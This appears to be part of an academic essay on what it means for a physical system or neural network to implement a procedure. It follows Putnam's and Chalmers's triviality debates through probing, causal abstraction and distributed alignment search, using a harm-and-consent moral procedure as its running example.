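- *We can draw up the pairing after we know what happened.* Copeland rejects this. On his view, we have to describe the system first and then keep the pairing fixed while the procedure generates descriptions of what the system does next.
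- *The pairing only has to fit what the system actually did.* Chalmers and Copeland both reject this, and so do defenders of the causal account, who add that the rock's temperature at one moment doesn't cause its temperature at the next. The sun does.
- *If everything implements everything, then it is worthless to say that a system implements something.* Curtis-Trudel rejects this.
- *Anything that implements the right procedure has a mind.* Schweizer rejects this premise, which the argument needs only for its conclusions about minds.

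### What the system would have done

The most influential reply is that, to implement a computation, a system must be disposed to make the right transitions, whether or not it ever makes them. A rock that warmed up in the morning would cool down from the same temperature in the evening, so its move from one temperature to the next was an accident of the morning's conditions.

Putnam tried to show that each state of the rock determined the next. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being who knew the rock's state and the conditions at its boundary could calculate how it would change. Chalmers replies that this being has too much information, because it also knows the boundary conditions during the minute it is trying to predict. A genuine implementation has to be reliable without that information.

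The construction also leaves out the person-by-person procedure's rules for patients who haven't consented. For these patients, the procedure stores W1 = 1 and forbids the operation, but nothing in the table corresponds to those steps. Putnam has matched only a *trace*, the series of states that the procedure goes through on one run, while the procedure also includes rules for cases that don't arise on that run. Chalmers therefore strengthens the second clause of the mapping account to cover every transition in the procedure, including those that never occur. For each transition, if the system were in a matching state, it would have to go on to a state matching the next step. *Computational Implementation* (2016) defends a related view, on which the system must move reliably between computational states in accordance with the model's instructions.

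This is the *counterfactual reply*, and it rules out the rock as Putnam described it. However, Chalmers then shows that a rock would meet the counterfactual requirement if it contained a *clock* and a *dial*. The clock is a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays in whichever of its many positions it is put. Regularities in radioactive decay might provide the clock, and scratches on the surface could serve as the dial.

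We write [i, j] for the state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. Each of the sixteen possible cases of harm and consent gets its own dial position. We pair [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and [4, 1] with the steps that the person-by-person procedure takes on the first case, pair [1, 2], [2, 2] and so on with its steps on the second, and do the same for the other fourteen. The dial never moves from position 1, but if it had been at position 7, the rock would have gone through the steps for the seventh case. Every transition is reliable, and every step of the procedure is paired with a state of the rock. Apart from a technical problem about what happens when the clock runs out, which Chalmers solves by giving the clock infinitely many states, this works for any finite automaton without inputs.

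Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to be worth implementing. Each state has only one possible successor, so the starting state determines the whole sequence, however many states there are. We want a moral procedure to do different things when it receives different information, which requires inputs.

### Adding inputs

Putnam agreed that a rock doesn't implement an automaton with inputs and outputs unless the rock has the right inputs and outputs. He argued for the weaker conclusion that any system with the right outputs implements every automaton that would produce them. This is almost as bad for our purposes, because a language model that gave the correct verdict in all sixteen cases would implement both the person-by-person and harm-first procedures, even if it had only memorised the answers. Appealing to the model's surroundings may not help. In *The Multiple-Computations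 Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker argue that a system's interaction with its environment can't single out one of the many computations it implements.

This argument also fails the counterfactual test, because it guarantees the right internal transitions only for the inputs the system actually received. Chalmers again repairs it, by adding an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a simple list of them. He then pairs each list with the state the procedure would be in after receiving those inputs.

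For example, a lookup table with an input memory would record H1 = 1 and C1 = 1 for the consenting patient. We pair that record with W1 = 0. If the patient hadn't consented, the record would have been H1 = 1 and C1 = 0, which we pair with W1 = 1. All the required counterfactuals are true, so the table implements the person-by-person procedure. But we, not the table, combined the information about harm and consent when we drew up the pairing.

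Chalmers's own example is a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives. If it is given a dial and an input memory, it implements a machine that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. He finds this hard to believe. He considers requiring the input memory to make a causal difference, but isn't sure this would work, since the calculation about primes makes no difference to the output either.

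He thinks the underlying problem is that the states of these automata have no parts. Even "W1 = 0 and W2 = 0" is a single state, so a single entry in a list can stand in for it. His own theory therefore divides states into parts that can vary independently.

The input memory is a realistic assumption for language models, because a model judging a story normally still has the whole story available. If a copy of the input is enough to make a system implement every procedure with the right verdicts, most language models already meet that condition.

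### Two disputes about the counterfactual reply

Bishop objects in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that transitions a system never makes can't matter. Tim Maudlin had raised a similar worry in 1989. Suppose we block a connection in a currently inactive part of a system. Some counterfactuals that were true of the system become false, but nothing that actually happens in it changes. It is hard to see how the blocked connection could change what the system is experiencing.

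This is a good objection to a theory of experience, and Chalmers says it deserves separate treatment. It is much less damaging to an account of following a procedure. With Markovits's dog-lover, for example, we want to count what he would have done had his dog needed him, even if it never does.

Others defend the counterfactual reply by counting. Consider a system with ten states, each of which has one successor. There are ten possible successors for each state, so there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, ways to arrange the transitions. A given system has only one of these arrangements. If we pair its states one-to-one with the states of a ten-state automaton, all we can choose is which name goes with which state, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to do that. The system therefore implements at most about 1 in 2,750 of the possible automata. With twenty states, the proportion is about 1 in 43 million.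 (This doesn't conflict with the clock-and-dial result, which relies on a system with many more states than the automaton.)

So the counterfactual demand does exclude nearly everything. But someone with stricter standards will want the number of implemented automata to be one, or close to one, not 3,628,800. Whether that standard is reasonable depends on what we want to know. An engineer may be happy to have ruled out 99.9% of the possibilities. For someone asking how a model reaches its moral verdicts, the fraction matters less than whether the person-by-person procedure and the lookup table are both still among the automata the system implements. Both are if the system keeps a record of its inputs and its states have no parts.

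### What the arguments refute

Schweizer accepts the simple mapping account and all its consequences, including that a bucket of water implements whatever program the human mind runs. This would give the bucket a mind only if we also accepted what Chalmers calls the *computational sufficiency thesis*, that implementing the right sort of program is enough for having a mind. Schweizer thinks this thesis is much too strong. Geologists have no comparable rule for exactly when a mass of rock is a tectonic plate, and electrical engineers design computers without worrying that walls might be running the same software. A theory of the mind should start from the capacities it is meant to explain, such as using language and planning. A bucket has none of these capacities, so a computational theory has nothing to explain about it.

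This seems a good defence of the computational theory of mind. It also lets us say that the rock doesn't respect anyone's values because it doesn't judge anything. But it doesn't help us distinguish between two language models that give the same verdicts, one by working them out and the other from memory. Both have the capacity we want to explain, and the simple mapping account by itself gives us no way to say that they exercise it differently.

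Curtis-Trudel also accepts that everything may implement everything, but denies that this makes claims about implementation trivial. The argument borrows an observation from Gottlob Frege. A pile of 52 playing cards is also one pack, so you can't give its number until you know whether to count cards or packs. This doesn't make counting trivial, because the answer is a matter of fact once we have settled what to count. Similarly, once we have fixed a way of labelling a system's physical states, it is a matter of fact whether the system implements a given procedure under those labels. This is a reasonable description of good practice, but it moves the difficulty to the choice of labels, where some philosophers appeal to simplicity or naturalness.

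Mark Sprevak, who has surveyed the triviality arguments, concludes that they refute the classical mapping account, on which a match in structure is enough for implementation. They don't refute more sophisticated accounts, but each of these avoids triviality only by taking on some other difficulty. Defenders of the counterfactual account, for instance, have to explain why unused transitions matter. Sprevak thinks we should welcome the arguments because they let us compare what we would have to give up to accept each theory. He tentatively proposes that more than one account of implementation is correct.

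Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, separates two problems that tend to be conflated in these arguments. A system's structure may match too many procedures, and even a definite structure may have too many interpretations. For example, the rule "H1 and not C1" could equally mean that someone gets wet if it rains on them and they have no umbrella. A better account of structure would solve the problem about the rock, but it wouldn't explain why a state concerns harm rather than rain.

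### Probes and the mapping account

If the simple mapping account were correct, it would be fairly easy to show that a neural network implements a moral procedure. Suppose researchers train one probe to read W1 from a layer of the network, a second to read W2 from the same layer, and a third to read the verdict from a later layer, and all three are right in all sixteen cases. The probes then define the function f, since they assign a value to every pattern of activations that occurs, and the order of the layers provides the transitions. Both clauses would be satisfied, and no further evidence would be needed. A single successful probe for harm, consent or wrongness wouldn't be enough, but researchers would only need to add more probes.

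Probes are much better evidence than Putnam's table. Researchers normally train a probe on some examples and test it on others, so they fix the pairing before they see the results, as Copeland requires. If a probe still works on new stories, that is also evidence about how the network responds to inputs in general, whereas we can't use the table to predict how the rock would behave on another day.

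Even so, the input memory shows how a probe can recover a value that the network never computes. Suppose a network follows the harm-first procedure and keeps H1, C1, H2 and C2 available until its last step, but never computes W1. A probe can still report W1 correctly in every case by subtracting C1 from H1 and reporting "1" if the result is above one half. The probe itself computes W1 from the values the network stored.

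One precaution is to use only very simple probes, such as *linear probes*, which multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The probe in the last paragraph is already linear, so the precaution doesn't help with W1. It does help with the verdict. Consider these four cases:

| H1 | C1 | H2 | C2 | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
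| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | forbid |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | forbid |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | permit |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | permit |

For any choice of weights, a linear probe's totals for the two forbidden cases add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do its totals for the two permitted cases. The probe therefore can't put both forbidden cases above a threshold and both permitted cases below it. If a linear probe can't read the verdict from the inputs but can read it perfectly from a later layer, the network has done some of the computation in between. This inference fails for more powerful probes. A 2025 theorem raises a related difficulty for matching networks to procedures.

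Even when the network has computed something itself, the result may have no effect on its answer. Suppose a network bases its verdicts only on whether the word "blood" appears, and happens to be right in the available test cases. One of its units computes W1 correctly, but all the weights leading out of that unit are zero. A probe on the unit would be right every time, and the mapping account would count W1 as a step toward the verdict, even though the network would give the same verdicts if we deleted the unit.

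Something like this could easily happen in a language model, although the unused information probably wouldn't be so neatly isolated. Keeping track of who is hurt and who agreed to what helps a model predict the next word of a story, because both affect what the characters say and do. We should therefore expect probes for harm and consent to succeed in a model that has learned from many stories, however it arrives at its moral verdicts.

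## Implementation as shared causal structure

A unit that computes W1 without affecting the verdict satisfies the mapping account but fails the causal account, which requires a system's parts to cause one another's states in the way the procedure specifies. To apply this requirement, we need to know what counts as a part. Chalmers gave an influential answer in the 1990s, and researchers who study neural networks now use a more precise one that they can test by experiment.

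### States with separate parts

Chalmers's *combinatorial-state automaton* is an abstract machine whose state is a list of values instead of a single item. Each place in the list has a rule specifying how its next value depends on the current list and the inputs. The person-by-person procedure fits this form, with the list [W1, W2] as its state. One rule sets W1 from H1 and C1, another sets W2 from H2 and C2, and the output depends on both W1 and W2.

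To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have internal states that we can divide into sub-states, one for each place in the list. Its inputs and outputs must correspond to the automaton's, and every transition in the automaton must match one that the system would reliably make. Chalmers adds that each place must correspond to an independent element of the system, and suggests that this means a separate region of space.

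This addition is meant to block the input-memory trick, in which a single record of all the inputs represented the procedure's whole state. The addition requires one part of the system to represent W1 and another to represent W2.

In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Sprevak (2012) argues that Chalmers's theory is not general enough, leaves a central notion unclear and fails to stop the triviality arguments.

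The complaint about generality concerns Chalmers's claim that we can rewrite any computation as a combinatorial-state automaton. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has a head that follows rules and a tape that holds data. In the rewritten version, both are places in one long list, and nothing requires the physical system to have different kinds of parts for them. The outputs are the same, but the description no longer captures how the machine works. We could label some places "head" and others "tape", but other kinds of computer would need other labels, and most of the explanation of how each computer works would then come from the labels.

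The pairing of physical states with mathematical ones is unclear. If it depends on somebody's mind, then so does computation, and cognitive scientists can't use computation to explain minds in non-mental terms. If it doesn't, the theory seems to commit us to the existence of mathematical objects. Measurement also pairs physical states with numbers and raises the same problem, so the problem is hardly a reason to reject Chalmers's theory in particular. Sprevak replies that it is still a worry, even if it is a general one.

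The complaint about triviality is the most serious. We can turn the list [W1, W2] into a single number, 2^W1 × 3^W2, which is 1, 2, 3 or 6 depending on the state. An automaton with these four numbers as its states has the same transitions as the original, but its states have no parts. The account therefore depends on the demand for independent elements, and separate regions of space are the wrong way to define independence. They aren't necessary, because a system could store different values in radio signals that occupy the same space at different frequencies. They aren't sufficient either. If we divide a rock into adjoining regions, then by Putnam's argument each region implements any simple automaton we like, and if we treat the borders between regions as their inputs and outputs, the whole rock implements a combinatorial-state automaton. Sprevak says it isn't hard to extend this construction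 to cover what the rock would have done in other circumstances, though he doesn't work out the details. He thinks Chalmers was right to demand independent parts, but would explain independence by what the parts represent.

The lack of generality matters little here, because the moral procedures we want to look for already consist of a few named results. The question about independence is much more important, because neural networks often store several values across the same units.

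### Interventions

A more recent approach explains independence by what happens when we change one part of a system. It starts from a *causal model*, which consists of variables, the possible values of each, and a mechanism that sets each variable's value from the values of others. The person-by-person procedure is a causal model with seven variables: the four inputs, W1, W2 and the verdict. A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for every activation and mechanisms that come from the weights.

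An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. For the patient who consents to a painful operation, H1 and C1 are both 1, so W1 is 0. If we intervene to set W1 to 1, the procedure forbids the operation, although its inputs still record that the patient consented. This differs from changing the case because everything before W1 stays the same.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) identifies two properties that make such interventions modular. If we intervene on two different variables, the order makes no difference. If we intervene twice on the same variable, the second intervention overrides the first. This suggests a way to understand independence without reference to space, in which W1 and W2 are separate parts if we can set either without disturbing the other. Two signals at different frequencies could pass this test even on the same wire.

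### When a procedure is an abstraction of a network

We can now say what it means for a network and a procedure to share a causal structure. We give each of the procedure's variables its own group of the network's variables, without any overlap between groups, and ignore any of the network's variables that are left over. For each group, we also give a function that translates its activations into a value of the procedure's variable. The procedure is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention on whole groups that we can translate, these two routes lead to the same result:

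- Intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result.
- Translate the intervention, make it on the procedure, and run the procedure.

In symbols, τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)). Here L is the network (the "low-level" model), H is the procedure (the "high-level" one), and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates values, and ω translates interventions.

Suppose one unit in a small network computes H1 − C1, another computes H2 − C2, and both replace negative totals with zero. The network adds the two activations and forbids the act if the sum is above one half. We pair the first unit with W1 and the second with W2. In the case of the consenting patient, both activations are 0. If we set the first to 1, the sum is 1 and the network forbids the operation. If we instead set W1 to 1 in the procedure, the procedure also forbids it.

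The network that relies on the word "blood" fails this test because setting its disconnected unit to 1 has no effect on its output, whereas setting W1 to 1 can change the procedure's verdict.

### Why activations may need rotating

So far each of the procedure's variables has had its own units, but this is rarely true in trained networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. The network treats the inputs as a point on a plane, rotates the point by 20 degrees about the origin, and stores the new coordinates in two units. It outputs "true" if the two activations add up to more than 1.8.

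| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Suppose we think the first unit stores the first input. We run the network on 0, 1 and replace the first unit's activation with the 0.60 it has when the inputs are 1, 1. If we were right, the network would now output "true", as if both inputs were 1. But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false".

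The first input is present but spread across both units. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly the two inputs. We can then replace the first coordinate, rotate forward and run the rest of the network. The sum is 1.88, and the output is "true", as predicted.

A rotation is one kind of *translation map*, an invertible re-description of the activations. It loses no information, so the rotated network is the same network described in different variables. By the definition in Geiger and colleagues' paper on computational explanation, a network implements a procedure if the procedure is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, where the translation comes from a suitable class. The class might contain only rotations, all linear maps, or every invertible function. The choice matters a great deal, because a 2025 theorem by Sutter and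 colleagues implies that without any restriction on the class, almost any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it.

### Distributed alignment search

In the toy network, we knew the angle in advance. In a real one, the activations at a single layer may be a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody knows which rotation to try. *Distributed alignment search*, which the 2023 paper introduced, finds one by training:

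1. Write the hypothesised procedure as a causal model, and choose a place in the network to look for its intermediate results.
2. Start with some rotation of the activations at that place. Assign a few of the rotated coordinates to each intermediate result and leave the rest unassigned.
3. Choose two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and run the network on both.
4. Rotate both sets of activations. Copy the coordinates assigned to one intermediate result from the source run into the base run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
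5. Make the same swap in the procedure, and compare the network's output with the procedure's.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat with many other pairs.

Step 4 is an interchange intervention on rotated activations. Researchers report the *interchange accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the procedure predicts. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes computing this score on pairs not used in training, which guards against a rotation that fits only the training pairs. In the original method, researchers must choose how many coordinates each result gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that learns this number too.

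Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on the earlier same-or-different task, in which each of two pairs can be matched or mismatched. They trained a small network to solve the task perfectly, then tested whether it first judged each pair separately. No grouping of the network's own units fitted this procedure, but after a rotation the interchange accuracy was 100%. The network had a separate result for each pair, but it spread both results over the same units.

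### Swapping harm and consent

Interchange interventions can also distinguish the two procedures in the running example, although their verdicts never differ. In the base case, a patient consents to a painful operation that doesn't affect person 2, so H1 = 1, C1 = 1, H2 = 0 and C2 = 0. The source case is the same except that the patient doesn't consent, so C1 = 0. We replace the first intermediate result in the base run with its value from the source run.

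In the person-by-person procedure, the first intermediate result is W1, which is 1 in the source, so after the swap the procedure forbids the operation. In the harm-first procedure, the first intermediate result is H1, which is 1 in both runs, so the swap changes nothing. The last step still receives C1 = 1 from the base, so the procedure still permits the operation.

Most pairs are less informative. There are 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, which makes 256 pairs. For the predictions to differ, three things must be true:

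- The base must not include harm to person 2 without consent, because then both procedures forbid the act whatever we do to the first result. This leaves 3 of person 2's 4 conditions.
- The source must include harm to person 1, because otherwise the swapped result is 0 in both procedures.
- Person 1's consent must differ between base and source, which can happen in 2 ways.

Whether the base includes harm to person 1 makes no difference (2 options), and neither does person 2's condition in the source (4 options). The predictions therefore differ in 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 pairs.

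Suppose a network follows the harm-first procedure perfectly, but researchers test the incorrect hypothesis that it stores W1 in the place where it actually stores H1. The network gives the predicted output in 208 of the 256 pairs, so its interchange accuracy is 81.25%.

The harm-first network's score is weaker evidence for the person-by-person procedure than it might look, because it is only about nine points higher than the score of an inert location, which has no effect on the output. After a swap at an inert location, the network still gives its verdict on the base. This is wrong only if person 2 isn't harmed without consent in the base and person 1 is harmed without consent in exactly one of the two cases. That happens in 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 of the 256 pairs, so the inert location scores 184/256, or 71.9%.

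The scores depend heavily on which pairs we use:

| Pairs tested | Location storing W1 | Location storing H1 | Inert location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 256 | 100% | 81.25% | 71.9% |
| The 72 in which swapping W1 should change the verdict | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| The 48 in which the two procedures make different predictions | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define interchange accuracy as an average over a chosen distribution of interventions, so the same network can score very differently under a different distribution. An accuracy of 81% therefore doesn't mean that the network follows the procedure 81% of the time. At one extreme, if every source is identical to its base, the swaps do nothing and the score is just the accuracy of the network's ordinary answers.

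### Partial scores and rival procedures

Real networks seldom match a procedure perfectly, so researchers need a way to interpret partial success. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) offered one approach. It studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One hypothesis was that a network first computes the relation between the sentences' objects, such as "odd idea" and "idea", and then uses it to reach its answer.

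They took 1,000 examples that a network based on the language model BERT had answered correctly, and looked for the largest subset in which every swap between two members gave the predicted output. At least one swap also had to change the answer, to rule out locations that had no effect on it. The largest subset had 383 examples, compared with 7 for an older kind of network that got only 46% of the test questions right.

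The match is exact within the subset, so it is more informative than an average. However, the researchers chose the subset after seeing the results, much as Putnam drew up his table after seeing what the rock did. We can't tell from the result which new sentences the network would treat the same way.

They also tested rival procedures that used slightly more or fewer words to compute the intermediate result. None did better than the original hypothesis, and several did much worse. But one rival, which also used the subject noun of the first sentence, fitted 372 of the 1,000 examples, 11 fewer than the original. That difference is little reason to prefer one procedure to the other.

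Another reason distributed alignment search needs baselines is that it tries a huge number of rotations, so it might find one that works by luck. The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tests this on a sentence task from the 2023 paper, in which the hypothesised procedure works out whether a sentence contains a negation and how two words are related. The best of three attempts to repeat the original result reached an interchange accuracy of 95%. The search reached at most 39% on a network with random weights. It reached 51% with the trained network but randomly shuffled predictions, and 50% with meaningless random variables in place of the real ones.

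These results are encouraging because they show that the method can't fit just anything, but they don't necessarily hold for other networks. The same post reports that in the 2023 paper's test on the same-or-different task, the score for untrained networks rose to 64% when the layer was very large compared with the input.

The post's author also points out that all the wrong hypotheses in these tests were obviously wrong, and that plausible ones would be a stronger test. In the running example, shuffled predictions might score around 50%, but the harm-first network scores 81.25% because the false hypothesis gets so much right. Comparing that score only with random baselines would make the false hypothesis look successful.

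### Perfect scores from copied inputs

Even perfect interchange accuracy can be misleading. In another experiment in the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. They hypothesised that the model computes whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". The interchange accuracy was 100%, but they then found that they could split the supposed representation of entailment into two representations, one for each word. The model had stored both words together and apparently compared them later.

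The same thing could happen with harm and consent. Suppose a network copies H1, C1, H2 and C2 into four separate units and then looks up the verdict in a table. We group the copies of H1 and C1 and pair the group with W1. If we replace both copies with their values from the source, the table gives the verdict that the person-by-person procedure predicts for all 256 pairs. We can do the same for W2. The person-by-person procedure is therefore a constructive abstraction of a network that has only memorised the answers.

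This result is awkward for the causal account. The requirement of separate parts was meant to exclude the lookup table. It does exclude a table that stores its inputs as a single indivisible record, but a table with a separate slot for each input meets the requirement without any translation. As with the probe that subtracted C1 from H1, we combined harm and consent ourselves when we chose how to read the group.

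We can detect this by swapping only part of the group. In the lookup network, we can replace the copy of C1 without changing the copy of H1. If the base is the consenting patient and the source is the patient who refuses, this swap changes the verdict, so the location must hold consent as a separate item. A unit that computes W1 has no separate part for consent. When the activations need rotating, researchers can search within the location for coordinates that carry harm or consent alone. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this kind of check in the same-or-different task and couldn't split the network's result for each pair into representations of the individual objects.

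### What the evidence would have to be

To show that a language model implements the person-by-person procedure, researchers would need high interchange accuracy for every intermediate result. A network might compute W1 for person 1 but store only H2 for person 2. It would score 100% on W1, and only the test of W2 would reveal that it treats the two people differently. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score on all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the procedure, including combined ones such as taking W1 from one source and W2 from another.

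The researchers would also need pairs that distinguish the hypothesis from its most plausible rivals. With a language model, the base and source might be two accounts of the same operation, identical except that the patient signs the consent form in one and refuses in the other. A random sample of stories could contain very few such pairs. The researchers should also test whether the location merely holds copies of the inputs, which requires swapping parts of it as well as the whole.

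Finally, they would have to report scores on the same pairs for an inert location, a network with random weights, and rival procedures. On the 48 separating pairs in the running example, the harm-first procedure scores 0% and an inert location scores 25%, so a score near 100% would be strong evidence against both. A score of 81% on all 256 pairs is exactly what a network following the harm-first procedure would get.

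## Why unrestricted matching proves too little

The translation maps in the last section were rotations, which are simple, but causal abstraction in general doesn't require simple maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow every invertible map, the tests rule out very little. This brings back something like Putnam's result about rocks, which interventions were supposed to prevent.

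### The theorem

The theorem says that a network implements every algorithm for a task if five conditions hold:

1. We could put all the possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some pattern of activations would make the rest of the network produce that output.
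4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the correct output for every input.

"Implements" here means passing every possible interchange intervention under some translation map.

The theorem's fifth condition limits it to algorithms whose outputs match the network's, so it is narrower than the summary Sutter and colleagues sometimes give, that any network maps to any algorithm. Putnam's rock implemented both a procedure that permits operations on consenting patients and one that refuses them. The theorem doesn't imply that a network that gives all sixteen verdicts in the running example correctly also implements the refusing procedure. It does imply that such a network implements both the person-by-person procedure and the harm-first procedure,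 if it meets the other conditions.

We can see why by looking at a layer with two units and only the first intermediate result. We number the sixteen cases from 1 to 16. By the second condition, each case produces its own pattern of activations, so we can re-describe the patterns so that both new coordinates equal the case's number. The pattern for case 7 becomes (7, 7), for example. The first coordinate now identifies the whole case, so we can read W1, H1, or anything else about the case from it.

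Next, we take the first coordinate from case 12 and put it into case 7. This gives (12, 7), which no input produces. The map still has to assign some activations to this combination, and we can choose which. We work out what the person-by-person procedure would output after the corresponding swap. If it would output "forbid", we choose an unused pattern of activations that makes the rest of the network output "forbid" too. The third condition guarantees that such patterns exist.

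Of the 256 combinations, 240 are mismatched. Once we handle all of them this way, the network has 100% interchange accuracy. We can get the same score for the harm-first procedure by changing only our choices for the 48 pairs on which the two procedures disagree. The general proof applies the same idea layer by layer. It works even for an infinite list of inputs because no list can contain all the real numbers.

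This is close to the input memory that Chalmers used to repair Putnam's argument. We calculated the effect of every swap ourselves and stored the answers in the map. The network contributed only a full record of the case and the ability to output either verdict.

The second condition is the easiest to break. In the small network from the last section, one unit computes W1, another computes W2, and nothing else reaches the output. W1 is 0 both when person 1 consents to a harm and when person 1 is neither harmed nor consenting, so this layer has the same activations in both cases. But after a swap that sets H1 to 1, the harm-first procedure permits the act in the first case, where person 1 consents, and forbids it in the second. Since the layer's activations don't distinguish the two cases, no map can make the network match the harm-first procedure there.

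When a network discards information, we can use that to rule out a rival procedure. But language models may not discard much. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly keeps every input distinct at every layer. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network of another type and found no two with the same activations.

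### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found from a limited number of examples. To test whether it can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each intermediate result must have its own units. The linear maps are essentially the rotations used in distributed alignment search. The non-linear maps are neural networks built so that every step can be undone, and adding layers makes them more powerful.

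The first experiment used the same-or-different task. With linear maps, the procedure that judges each pair separately fitted the first layer well and the third much less well, which seemed to show where the network judged the pairs. With non-linear maps, the procedure fitted every layer almost perfectly.

They then tried networks whose weights were still random. These networks can't do the task, yet the most powerful map reached an interchange accuracy of over 80%.

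The results for language models were more striking. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If the sentence names Juana and Kristi, and Kristi is the giver, the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesised procedure works out whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The researchers used four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Only the two largest learn the task during training, but with a non-linear map, untrained models of all four sizes reached 100% interchange accuracy.

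These experiments go beyond the theorem in two ways. Untrained models break its fifth condition, since they don't solve the task. The maps also worked on sentences outside their training data, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The maps had probably learned to do much of the task themselves. An untrained model still carries enough information about a sentence for a powerful map to work out who the giver is. The map can then produce activations that lead to the right name, so the score measures what the map and the model can do together.

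Training reduced how powerful the map had to be. The largest model began to get the answers right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that training puts the relevant information into a simpler form. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to trust linear maps more for this reason, but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

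Defenders of causal abstraction have good replies to these results. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it stores a separate answer for every swap. In one follow-up experiment, the researchers trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names. Even powerful maps failed on the untrained model, but on the trained model a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one did fairly well. For moral judgment, the equivalent would be to train a map on stories about hospitals and test it on stories about debts.

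Some algorithms also failed to fit in practice. One candidate for the same-or-different task copies the first input and computes the rest in a single step, and its score stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm when it had only 1,000 examples to learn, but not when it had 1.28 million. A map that does what the theorem describes would have to be far more complicated.

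These replies show that we can tell a trained model from an untrained one if we test the map on sufficiently new material. It is less clear that we could tell which of two procedures a trained model follows. The experiment with new names didn't compare rival procedures. If a trained model stores harm and consent separately, a map might combine them correctly in new stories as well as old ones.

### Many explanations of one tiny network

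The problem also arises without powerful maps. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used only groups of the network's own units, and the networks were small enough for a systematic search of the possible explanations. The main example is a network with two inner layers of three units each that computes *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

One way to explain such a network is to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out which logical step each of its units performs. One search found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations that fit its activations, for a total of 45,543.

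A unit can have more than one interpretation because we can map its activations to truth values in different ways. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes whether at least one input is true if we count any activation above 0 as "true", and whether both are if we count only 2. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In each, one unit in the first layer computes whether at least one input is false, and another computes whether both are. The interpretations differ in which unit does which, and in how the later units use the results.

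That search didn't use interchange interventions, so defenders of the causal account could say it tested the wrong thing. But the researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network where swaps have the predicted effects. They tried two algorithms for exclusive or and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

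Larger networks had many more explanations:

| | Two units per layer | Five units per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median number of circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of perfect matches to an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers couldn't list every explanation of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

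The causal test still excluded many explanations. In one of the small networks, the researchers tried all 56 formulas for exclusive or up to a certain complexity, and only four matched perfectly. Many of the surviving explanations also differ only in which units they assign to a step, which doesn't matter much if we want to know whether a model takes consent into account. And exclusive or has just four possible inputs, so there are few swaps on which an explanation could fail. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models use the same units for a huge number of tasks, which might leave even fewer explanations, although they also have far more units to search.

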